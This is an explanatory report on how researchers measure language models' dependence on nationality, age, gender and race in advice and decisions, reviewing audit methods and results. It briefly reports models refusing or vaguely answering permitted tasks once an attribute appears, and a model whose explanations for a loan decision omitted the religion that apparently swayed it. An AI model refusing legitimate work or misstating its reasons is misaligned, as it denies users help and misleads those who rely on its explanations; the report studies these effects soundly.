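# How language-model advisers use nationality, age and other personal attributes, and how to measure it

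## What it means for advice to depend on an attribute

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how to invest or where to study, and organisations use them to sort job and loan applications. Many of these requests include a personal attribute, such as nationality, age, gender, race or wealth, or details from which a reader could guess one. Advice depends on an attribute when changing only that attribute in the request changes what the model tends to answer. Researchers study this dependence in work on bias, discrimination and fairness, and they took their main method from economists who study hiring.

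Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot and asks whether to approve it. The applicant is a 34-year-old Canadian engineer with a steady salary and a small existing debt who wants to borrow €20,000 over five years. The officer then opens a new conversation and sends the same text with "Canadian" changed to "Nigerian". These two requests form a matched pair. They are identical except for the attribute, so a difference between the answers should come from that word.

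The design descends from audit studies, in which researchers send comparable applicants to real employers and compare the responses. Early audits used trained actors. Critics objected that even matched actors always differ in some way, and that actors who know a study's purpose may act accordingly. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used written résumés instead. They answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and gave each résumé at random a name that sounded White (Emily Walsh) or African-American (Lakisha Washington). Résumés with White names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in schooling or experience could not explain the result.

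The experiment is easier to run on a language model. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages over many employers. A chatbot with its memory features switched off retains nothing between conversations, so a researcher can give both versions to the same model as often as the budget allows.

### Telling an effect from random variation

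Each version must be run many times because models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates. Suppose the model approves our engineer 70 per cent of the time, whatever the nationality. Two independent runs will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, so a single pair that comes back "approve" and "refuse" is almost no evidence that nationality matters. A more useful measure is the gap, which is the approval rate for one nationality minus the rate for the other, in percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance fluctuation) is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 6.5 points. With 1,000 runs of each, it falls to about 2 points. A true gap of five points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance with 100 runs of each version, but fairly clear with 1,000. That result would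 still cover only this one application, so studies also use many different applications.

Chance can explain much more of a difference for some models and tasks than for others. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign urgency levels to emergency patients. Swapping the patient's gender and first name changed the level in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figure was 11.7 per cent, while running the same prompt twice gave different answers only 0.4 per cent of the time. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that repeating a test of moral choices unchanged moved results by about 1 to 2.5 points on average.

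Even a difference larger than this random variation may have little to do with the attribute, because models also react to rewording that doesn't change the meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9 per cent of the answers changed. When they kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence instead, 14.1 per cent changed. On another set of clinical cases, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a difference larger than the variation from repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 were no longer distinguishable when compared with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text.

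That is a serious warning for any audit that only counts changed answers, but it does not show that attributes have no effect. A count of changes ignores direction, so it can miss a small, consistent shift. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did, yet it cut the odds the model gave to "professor" by roughly two fifths.

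The spread across more than two groups can't be compared directly with the difference between two runs, because the spread tends to grow with the number of groups even when there is no bias. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two random scores. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave each applicant profile six names, crossing three racial groups with two genders. An earlier draft of the paper compared the spread across the six groups with the difference between two runs, and wrongly treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of large disparities.

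### Judging a third person and advising the user

The user is the person who types the request, and the subject is the person the decision or advice is about. In the loan example, these are different people. When an officer, recruiter or landlord asks about an applicant, the subject may never learn that a chatbot took part. When someone asks how to invest her own savings, she is both user and subject. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) introduced the distinction between third-person fairness, towards people being evaluated, and first-person fairness, towards the user. It argued for studying first-person fairness because people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and because the provider's usage policies prohibited certain high-stakes automated decisions about others.

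Decisions about a third person and advice to a user need different measurements. A researcher can count the yes-or-no answers that decisions often produce, but advice varies in how many options it lists, how firmly it recommends them and how much it explains. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) give the example of two users who ask for the same help negotiating a salary, where one gets assertive tactics and the other gets hedged suggestions. The attribute also reaches the model in different ways. An officer's file states it or includes a name that suggests it, whereas a user may reveal it through dialect or through a remark from weeks ago that the assistant has stored. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that a model could pass every third-person test and still serve some users worse, so a good score in one situation cannot replace testing in the other.

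### Four routes into the answer

A model can use an attribute as a reason for its advice. It may state that reason, as when it recommends a shorter mortgage because the borrower is 68, or leave it unstated. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives a matched pair of loan applications that differ in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and neither explanation cited religion as a factor. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, members of minority religions won approval 3.7 percentage points more often.

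Even when an attribute is deleted, a model can infer it from a proxy, which is a feature associated with the attribute, such as a surname, dialect, college or sports club. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which models made racist decisions from dialect alone, and other work in which the prose of résumés revealed demographic identity even after identifying details were removed. For a proxy to affect a decision in this way, the model must connect it with the attribute, and that connection must change the decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that these two steps must be kept separate, because a model that links a surname to an elite university has shown an association with status, but this does not by itself show whom the model would hire.

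The model may also assume facts that the request leaves out. If the application doesn't say how long the engineer has worked, a model may implicitly credit the Canadian with ten years and the Nigerian with four. Models do invent such differences when a task calls for made-up details. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI in scientific peer review, found that an OpenAI model wrote systematically different career profiles for names that signalled different genders and races. A researcher can test for such assumptions by stating the missing fact in both versions. If the gap between the answers shrinks once both versions state eight years' experience, the assumption probably caused part of it.

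Finally, the attribute can trigger a rule. Developers train models to avoid discrimination, and a mention of race or age may lead to a refusal or a vaguer answer than the facts justify. Two of the ten models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) refused a hiring test that varied the candidate's age. A model that refuses can still lean towards one answer. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested a commercial model called Jev, which returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. When the context did not settle which of two people fitted a description, Jev declined to choose in 99.5 per cent of cases, but its probabilities still leaned towards the stereotype. A rule can also create a gap by itself, if the model assesses the Canadian but advises the officer to seek expert help about the Nigerian.

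### When a difference is a fault

Showing that a gap exists does not establish that it is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute, and treat unfairness as a separate judgement about the task. Yang and colleagues likewise say that their method measures sensitivity, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. That judgement depends on whether the attribute is neutral, meaning that it is not in itself a reason to decide for or against the person. Whether an attribute is neutral can vary from task to task.

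Age is relevant to retirement saving because it indicates how long the money can stay invested. A 64-year-old who needs the money next year can't wait out a fall in share prices as a 30-year-old can, so the same portfolio would be bad advice for at least one of them. But if the older saver says she won't touch the money for twenty years and the model still recommends cash, it has given her age too much weight.

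By contrast, whether a shop should take back a faulty kettle depends on the fault, the receipt and the terms of sale, not on the customer's age. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested a model on 70 yes-or-no decisions, including some about refunds, returns and warranties, where a consistent gap by age is hard to defend.

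Visa requirements often depend on nationality by law. When someone asks whether she needs a visa for a two-week holiday, the answer should depend on her passport, and a model that gave every traveller the same answer would misinform some of them. This does not by itself justify using nationality to judge whether an applicant is honest or would do a job well. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) simulated choices between immigration applicants and found that country of origin was among the least influential factors, and that most of the estimated country effects were not statistically significant.

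The credit application is the hardest of the four cases. Unlike income, debts and past repayment, nationality doesn't bear directly on whether a borrower will repay. But a lender has some reason to care whether the borrower is allowed to stay in the country for the five years of the loan, and whether it could recover the debt if the borrower left. Nationality is a poor guide to either. A Nigerian with permanent residence has a more secure right to stay than a Canadian whose permit expires in six months. Nationality is therefore a proxy for a fact the lender could ask about, and it adds little once the application states that fact.

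Citing cases like these, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* to treating every difference as a defect. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model treats groups identically. They criticize the set of 70 decisions just mentioned, which includes whether to go on a date with someone and counts it as discrimination if the answer varies with the person's age or gender. Equal treatment can be a mistake, as when a model is asked which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum from persecution in a given country and year. If it answers "neither" to be even-handed, it may be factually wrong. US law also has exceptions to its general ban on discrimination. For example, a synagogue hiring a director to plan its policies may restrict the search by religion.

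Wang and colleagues built eight sets of questions around this idea. Each has 1,000 questions whose right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 whose right answer treats them alike. Let A be the number of questions of the distinguishing kind on which the model picks the correct group, and F the number of questions of the other kind on which it wrongly picks any group at all. The two scores are

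- difference awareness = A / 1,000
- contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A model with A = 600 and F = 200 scores 0.6 and 0.75. A model that always calls the groups equal has A = 0 and scores 0 on difference awareness, however well it does on ordinary fairness tests. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that half of the eight sets rest on values a critic may reject, such as the view that employers should make an extra effort to recruit groups that are underrepresented in an occupation. The other four sets rest on facts and are harder to dispute, and they are enough to show that a gap of zero cannot be the goal in every task.

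Some attributes are also protected, meaning that local law restricts or forbids basing certain decisions on them. Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as age or race (which includes nationality). Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

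A matched pair is suited to detecting direct dependence but can miss indirect dependence. If the model requires five years of domestic credit history from every applicant, the Canadian and the Nigerian in our pair get the same answer, even though the requirement puts recent immigrants as a group at a disadvantage.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

Studies in this field use "implicit" in two unrelated senses. Tamkin and colleagues use it for how a prompt conveys a personal attribute. Their explicit prompts state race and gender ("a 30-year-old white female accountant"), and their implicit prompts give a name from which the model can infer both. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, use it for how they measure the model's attitude. In their explicit test, they asked eight models directly who usually performs a given job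 or household task in a given country. In their implicit test, they asked for a film or podcast about a person in that role, without mentioning gender, and recorded the protagonist's gender. The direct answers tracked a survey of local people fairly closely, but the generated stories shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

A test can be explicit in one sense and implicit in the other. A matched pair that states the applicant's gender carries an explicit signal, but psychologists would call it an implicit measure because it infers the model's leaning from its behaviour. This report uses "implicit signal" only when the text hints at the attribute without stating it, and calls the other sense "an attitude that shows in behaviour". Hinting at a group and naming it are not interchangeable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization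 and Bias* (2026) finds that the choice of cue can change the conclusion about whether a model is biased.

### What a changed word signals

An objection to the whole method is that changing one word of an application changes the reader's picture of the applicant in many ways. If "Canadian" becomes "Nigerian", a careful reader updates several beliefs at once, about where the applicant went to school, whether he has a long credit record in the lender's country, whether he supports relatives abroad, and what permit he holds. Some of these inferences may be reasonable given how little the application reveals. Yang and colleagues describe every such edit in causal-inference terms as a compound treatment, because it bundles the attribute with everything else the new wording conveys.

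Bertrand and Mullainathan faced a version of this problem, since employers might have been reacting to social class and not to race. They used birth records to check whether, within each racial group, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers earned more callbacks, and found that they did not. About 70 per cent of the mothers of girls named Kenya had finished high school, against 31 per cent for Latonya, yet the callback rates were 8.7 and 9.1 per cent. This result is reassuring about American employers in the early 2000s, but it does not transfer to language models. When Morla and colleagues asked their models what the names suggested, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social status they inferred varied with race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, therefore treats its results as responses to a composite signal and not to race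 alone.

The problem gets worse when a signal conveys more information about the candidate. Bertrand and Mullainathan signalled race with names rather than membership of a minority organisation because they suspected that membership would convey more than race. Some recent audits use richer signals. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), the résumé signalling an Arab candidate adds that the candidate speaks Arabic as well as English and has worked or studied in the Middle East and North Africa. An employer with clients in Cairo would have good reason to prefer that résumé. A difference in results between it and the plain version therefore mixes the effect of ethnicity with the effect of a second language.

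Abeliuk and colleagues accept that real names signal ethnicity and class together, and argue that a test that artificially separated the two would no longer resemble anything users meet. This seems right, because the Nigerian engineer cannot tell the bank his nationality without its associations, and if he loses the loan because of that word, the loss is real whichever association caused it. But a matched pair measures only the effect of the signal, associations included. Showing that the model responds to nationality itself takes further experiments.

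In one such experiment, Young and Matthews changed the name and the gender word separately in two models that both tended to rate women as less urgent. The gender word alone produced this tendency in DeepSeek-V3.1, while in Gemini-3-Flash it appeared only when the name and gender word changed together. An equivalent test for nationality would add the applicant's residence permit, credit record and source of income to both versions and measure the remaining gap. Even that is not a perfect control. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues that each fact added to a prompt can also change how the model interprets the situation. For instance, mentioning the Canadian applicant's permanent residence permit implies that the applicant lives outside Canada, which the original application didn't state.

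## Yes-or-no decisions about people who differ in one attribute

A test needs many kinds of decision, and a common scale for comparing them, to show more than how a model treats one loan application. Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a test with both in 2023, and later studies reuse its decisions. In each one, someone describes a person and asks the model for a yes or a no, which is the simplest form of advice.

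### Seventy templates and 9,450 prompts

The team first prompted a language model for topics on which people might want a decision, and ended up with 96. The model then wrote a template for each topic, a paragraph with blanks for age, race and gender that ends in a yes-or-no question. A "yes" had to be the good outcome for the subject, such as getting a loan. The researchers read all 96 templates and dropped 26. Some mentioned children or students, so filling in the blanks could produce a 90-year-old child. Others asked questions where a "yes" benefited nobody in particular, such as whether to issue a weather warning. The remaining 70 range from parole and organ transplants to backstage passes.

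The hiring template, for example, describes an accountant with an excellent academic record and glowing references, but she has little experience and would need a lot of training. A reasonable reader could decide either way, so even a weak preference about a personal attribute might change the answer.

The researchers filled the blanks with nine ages (20 to 100 in steps of ten), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five racial groups (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American). That makes 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 versions of each template and 9,450 prompts overall. Two versions of a template form a matched pair if they differ in only one blank. In a second set of prompts, a name such as Jalen Washington replaced the stated race and gender.

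A language model gives every possible next word a probability before one is drawn. The researchers recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to avoid running each prompt hundreds of times. Together these made up more than 99 per cent of the total on average, so other answers hardly mattered. This method removes the random variation that makes a single pair of chatbot answers so uninformative. It works less well for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because the written reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches "yes" or "no". Researchers testing such a model have to run each prompt repeatedly.

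### The discrimination score

Tamkin and colleagues turned each pair of probabilities into log-odds in two steps:

- p = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))
- log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 73 per cent chance has log-odds of 1, and a 90 per cent chance has log-odds of about 2.2. The team then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average effect of each attribute while allowing approval levels and sensitivity to each attribute to vary between decisions. A group's discrimination score is its estimated shift in log-odds relative to a 60-year-old white man, so a positive score means the group is treated more favourably than he is. The researchers chose white and male as historically privileged groups, but they chose 60 only because it is the average of the nine ages.

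Because every template appears with every combination of attributes, simply subtracting one group's average log-odds from another's gives nearly the same result as the regression, as the team confirmed. However, the regression fits a straight line to age, so it would not detect a model's preference for 40-year-olds over both 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds. It also adds the effects of race and gender together, so it cannot show whether Black women fare better or worse than the two separate effects imply.

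A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.72. What that does to the probability depends on where it starts:

| Chance of "yes" for the reference person | Chance with a score of +1.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

Tamkin and colleagues used log-odds because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. If a model approves 95 per cent of reference applicants, no group's approval rate can be more than five points higher, however strongly the model favours that group. Averaging such small differences would make a model look even-handed merely because it approves nearly everyone. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and their distribution is closer to the bell curve that the regression assumes.

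Readers cannot tell from a log-odds score how many people get a different answer. A move from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth 2.3 on this scale, more than twice the move from 50 to 73 per cent, yet it changes the outcome for fewer than one applicant in a thousand. A few near-certain decisions can therefore dominate an average. Percentage points can also mislead, because a small gap in approvals can be a large relative difference in refusals. If a model approves 96 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the gap is six points, and the model refuses the second group about two and a half times as often as the first.

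The effect of a discrimination score also depends on how an organisation uses the output. If it always takes the likelier answer, raising the probability of approval from 90 to 96 per cent changes nothing, but lowering it from 55 to 45 per cent, a score of only −0.4, turns an approval into a refusal. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the approval rate.

### What Claude 2.0 did by default

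Tamkin and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Without added instructions about fairness, the model was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and non-white people than for otherwise identical white men, and less likely for people over 60 than for younger people. The pattern held across most of the decisions, with scores almost always positive for Black subjects and almost always negative or neutral for older subjects.

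The result for race is the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among American employers. Tamkin and colleagues offered two possible explanations but tested neither. The people who rated the model's answers during training may have had different preferences from the median American voter. Or the model may have overgeneralized from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism.

The effects for race and non-binary gender were much smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the attribute, though the favour was still statistically significant for every group except Black subjects. Perhaps the model was less sure of the person's race or gender, or perhaps it inferred them correctly but gave them less weight. The scores alone can't separate these explanations.

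Both sets stated age as a number. The named applicant was still "70 years old", so the disfavour towards older people was a response to an explicit signal in both sets. The second set is therefore not "implicit" about age, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would react to indirect signals such as a graduation year, a long career or a mention of grandchildren.

The team also checked whether its results depended on the style of the prompts by having a language model rewrite the templates in the first person, as formal bullet points, as lists of pros and cons, with emotional pleas, and with typos and missing words. The direction of the effects stayed largely the same, though emotional wording made them larger and formal bullet points made them smaller. One turn of phrase is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern, but "yes" was still the good outcome in every prompt.

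### Asking the question the other way round

If a model says "yes" more readily about women than about men, whatever the question, it will appear to favour women in every test where "yes" is the good answer. Reversing the question reveals this tendency. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had a language model write an opposite version of each of the 9,450 prompts with stated attributes. A question about approving a loan might become one about rejecting it, making "no" the favourable answer. They computed the discrimination score separately for the positive and negative forms.

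Lim and colleagues focused on eight small open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). These are their scores for women relative to men:

| Model | "Yes" is favourable | "No" is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | −0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.090 | −0.694 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.141 | 0.059 |
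| Gemma 3 4B | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.060 | −0.035 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.074 | 0.068 |

All eight models slightly favoured women when "yes" was the good answer. Reversing the question, so that "no" was the good answer, made every model less favourable to women, and three then favoured men. The change was largest for Qwen2.5 7B. If a man has a 50 per cent chance of the good outcome, its scores correspond to a 52 per cent chance for a woman when "yes" is the good answer and 33 per cent when "no" is.

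One possible explanation is that a model has both an underlying lean towards a group, m, and an extra readiness to say "yes" when that group comes up, y. If the two simply add, the positive form measures m + y and the negative form m − y, so half the sum of the two scores gives m and half the difference gives y. For Qwen2.5 7B, m is about −0.30 and y about 0.39, so an audit using only the positive form would report a slight favour towards women even though the underlying lean is against them. For Llama 3.1 8B, m is about 0.11 and y only 0.02, so either form alone would give a roughly correct estimate of m.

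This split doesn't explain everything. Models also misread negation, and a model that misunderstands a question about refusal will produce a difference for that reason alone. The results for non-binary people also don't follow the same pattern. Between the positive and negative forms, Gemma 3 12B went from 0.215 to −0.247 while Qwen2.5 14B went from 0.193 to 0.536, so no fixed correction for wording would work for both.

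Qwen2.5 3B's score of exactly zero may not mean that it judged applicants fairly, because a model that gave every applicant the same answer would also score zero.

Lim and colleagues found that both the bias and its dependence on wording tended to shrink in larger models, although Qwen2.5 7B did far worse than the 3-billion-parameter version. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem in much larger commercial chatbots. But their findings do affect how to interpret the Claude 2.0 results, which used only the positive form of the question. Some of that model's apparent favour towards women and non-white people could have been a tendency to answer yes.

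To make answers more consistent, Lim and colleagues had the model restate the question in the opposite form, write itself a short guideline and revise its first answer. This takes four model calls instead of one. The resulting answers were generally less biased and depended less on wording than those from simpler fairness prompts, some of which widened the difference between the two forms of the 70 decisions.

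### What models state and what their characters do

An easier way to look for bias is to ask a model directly what it thinks of different groups. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) tested whether such answers predict behaviour. It used four situations: whether to evacuate before an uncertain flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about an opposing candidate, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. It paired each situation with each of three attributes (gender, race and political ideology), giving 12 cases.

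To measure stated attitudes, they told the model that someone had made a particular choice, such as evacuating, and asked which group that person most likely belonged to. The model could answer "unknown", and they left those answers out of the bias measure. To measure enacted attitudes, they had the model invent 100 characters for each group, with a name, a background and a personality, and then play each character and make the choice. They measured bias as the highest group's choice rate minus the lowest group's, on a scale from 0 to 1. To allow for chance, they simulated how large this difference would be if all groups behaved alike, and counted a case as significant only when the observed difference exceeded 95 per cent of the simulated values.

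Four generations of OpenAI models gave these results:

| Model | Stated: significant cases (of 12) | Stated: average spread | Enacted: significant cases (of 12) | Enacted: average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0.00 | 9 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.08 | 11 | 0.55 |

When asked directly, GPT-4o made a significant distinction in only one case, answering "liberal" all 500 times when asked about the politics of someone in the protest scenario. But when it played the characters, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed the official advice to stay away from the protest, and none of the Black or Native American characters did. Of 200 conservative characters, 198 chose to be plumbers, while 124 of 200 liberal characters chose to be astronauts.

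GPT-4o's large gender and race gaps in the flood scenario depended on the model inferring a person's likely behaviour from the group label. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write a character for that scenario, their instructions asked how likely the person would be to evacuate and in what circumstances, so the model's later choice could simply follow what it had already written. The gaps disappeared when they supplied only a name and a group, or had the model write the character without reference to the flood. The experiment does not show that newer models hide their prejudices better. In a lending decision, a full application would leave the model less to invent about the applicant.

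The characters were also making their own choices, rather than the model judging somebody else. People in different groups sometimes behave differently, and an accurate simulation would reflect that. Li and colleagues found six predictions about group differences that several human studies supported, and GPT-4o's characters matched the direction of all six. For example, women evacuated more often than men. But the simulated differences were too large. Ninety-nine per cent of the conservative characters preferred plumbing to space travel, which no survey of real conservatives would find.

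GPT-3's low enacted score isn't evidence of fairness either. Most of its characters acted alike whatever their description, and a model can overreact to a description only if it takes the description into account. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger gaps in later models may be a side effect of greater ability.

Mentioning an attribute category also changed behaviour. Averaged across genders, 73 per cent of the characters defined by gender evacuated, compared with 39 per cent of those defined by politics, averaged across ideologies. These two sets of characters can't both represent the same public, since people with political views also have a gender. A matched pair that compares "conservative" with "liberal" would miss this effect because both versions mention politics, so detecting it requires a third version that doesn't.

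GPT-4-turbo made no significant distinction in any of the 12 cases when asked directly, but it produced significant differences in nine when its characters had to act. A test that finds no distinctions in a model's direct answers is therefore weak evidence that its decisions will show none.

### What developers publish

Developers report bias tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing when it is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, includes results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Each BBQ question describes two people and asks which one fits some description. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. With no further information, the right answer is that it's unknown. Another version adds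 that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old.

Mythos 5.1 answered 100 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly and 89.9 per cent of those with enough information. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 and 82.1 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.6 and 72.4 per cent. These models almost never fall back on a stereotype when the question is ambiguous, and their errors come mostly when the text does identify the person.

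The card also gives a bias score, which is positive when errors tend to match stereotypes and negative when they tend to contradict them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.03 per cent on ambiguous questions. This tells us little beyond the model's accuracy, because a model that always answers "unknown" to those questions makes no errors that could show bias. On the informative questions it scored −0.91 per cent. Anthropic explains that the model was marginally more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer matched a stereotype. An example would be a question where the text shows that the 78-year-old was the forgetful one.

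BBQ is more like the direct questions in Li and colleagues' study than a loan decision. Its questions are about strangers and always include "unknown" as a safe answer, whereas a lender's question comes with a page of relevant facts and requires a decision. Wording matters here too, at least for small models. Lim and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 on disability questions phrased neutrally or positively and +28.1 on those phrased negatively, so an average over both would have hidden much of the bias.

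The other two tests in the bias section of Anthropic's card cover political even-handedness and elections. None of the three has the model approve or refuse a person with a stated attribute, although Anthropic researchers devised the method for testing this. OpenAI's bias testing has a different emphasis, and its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 includes a test of first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the user. A bank that wants to know whether a model approves older applicants less often would learn little from a good result on either company's tests. Recent evidence on such questions comes mainly from outside audits, such as Arcuschin and colleagues' test of loan decisions.

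### From invented cases to real ones

Short invented cases are a good way to establish whether a personal attribute causes a difference in a model's decisions. Researchers can use them to test a model before any organisation uses it, and to study decisions where experimenting with real applicants would be unethical. These tests cost less than a field study, and researchers can repeat them on each new model.

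Estimating the harm to actual applicants is much harder, because it depends on who applies. Fairness rules for selection often compare approval rates, and may require one group's rate to be at least 80 per cent of another's. Suppose two groups differ by a discrimination score of 1.0. If their approval rates are 50 and 73 per cent, the ratio is 68 per cent and the lender fails. If the rates are 90 and 96 per cent, the ratio is 94 per cent and the lender passes. The score from the invented cases does not show which situation the lender is in. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) does not prescribe such outcomes for general-purpose models for a similar reason, because developers cannot foresee many of the uses. It recommends that developers disclose information and run tests instead, so that whoever knows the context can act on what they report.

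The cases are also only a paragraph long, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, whereas a real request might include a résumé, medical records or a long exchange with the model. More text could weaken an attribute's influence by supplying better reasons for a decision, or strengthen it by adding hints about who the person is. Because a language model proposed the topics, the 70 decisions may also overrepresent the uses that language models tend to suggest.

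A loan officer may overrule a biased recommendation or accept it without much thought. Tamkin and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, as a reason not to treat human review as a sufficient safeguard. They also say that doing well on their test would not justify using a model for high-stakes decisions.

A lender can partly make up for the limits of a general score by testing its own system. It could remove the identifying details from a sample of past applications, change one attribute at a time, and run the original and changed versions through the prompt its staff use, asking once whether to approve the loan and once whether to reject it. The lender would then have the approval rates that a general score leaves out, and the results would cover the borderline applicants it actually sees.

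## Attributes the model infers instead of being told

A lender can delete the word "Nigerian" from an application and still leave proxies for it, such as a degree from Lagos, fluency in Yoruba or a post in a Nigerian community association. Anonymisation, the removal of names and other identifying details before anyone assesses an application, works only if the remaining details don't reveal the attribute or the reader doesn't use those that do. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites studies suggesting that employers infer gender from other signals in résumés without names. Language models can make the same inferences, and do so for every applicant.

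### What an anonymised résumé still reveals

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested anonymised job applications in Singapore. They collected 100 job descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each. Every résumé had a minor weakness, such as slightly too little experience, so that its score could rise or fall. They then added a short section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, in five versions for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. For example, one of the Malay men practises silat, a martial art, and helps with crowd control at Friday prayers, while one of the Chinese women plays the guzheng, a kind of zither, and sings K-pop. Including one unmarked résumé per job, there were 4,100 résumés. All the résumés for a given job listed the same qualifications.

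Models usually identified the groups correctly. Tan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Human volunteers did about as well, which is unsurprising because the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical hints.

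Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the language line alone, but not gender. Adding activities raised its gender score from 0.47 to 0.77, then volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. An employer who deleted the most revealing hobby would therefore still leave several weaker hints that the model could combine.

Deleting the language line doesn't stop models from inferring ethnicity either. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language. They varied only the description of community involvement, activities and interests, to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models identified the intended background about 76 per cent of the time. The models were always right when the hints were explicit, but with the faintest hints the rate ranged from 9 to 69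 per cent depending on the model. Software can delete a "Languages" field by rule, but hints spread through sentences are harder to remove without losing what the applicant wanted to tell the employer.

### From recognising a group to treating it differently

A model may be able to guess an applicant's ethnicity without using it in its decisions. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models for an effect on decisions in two ways. In the first, a model compared a marked résumé with the unmarked one for the same job and chose one or called a tie. With a win counted as 1 and a tie as half, the average gap between the most and least favoured groups was 6.5 percentage points.

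In the second test, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the highest score given for a job. If the added section made no difference, all 41 résumés for a job would tie, and every group would reach the top score every time. On average, groups reached it for only about 30 per cent of jobs, and the best and worst groups differed by 6.3 percentage points. The added section therefore affected scores considerably, but only part of that effect was related to the applicant's group. Chinese men most often came first in both tests, while Malay and Indian applicants tended to come last.

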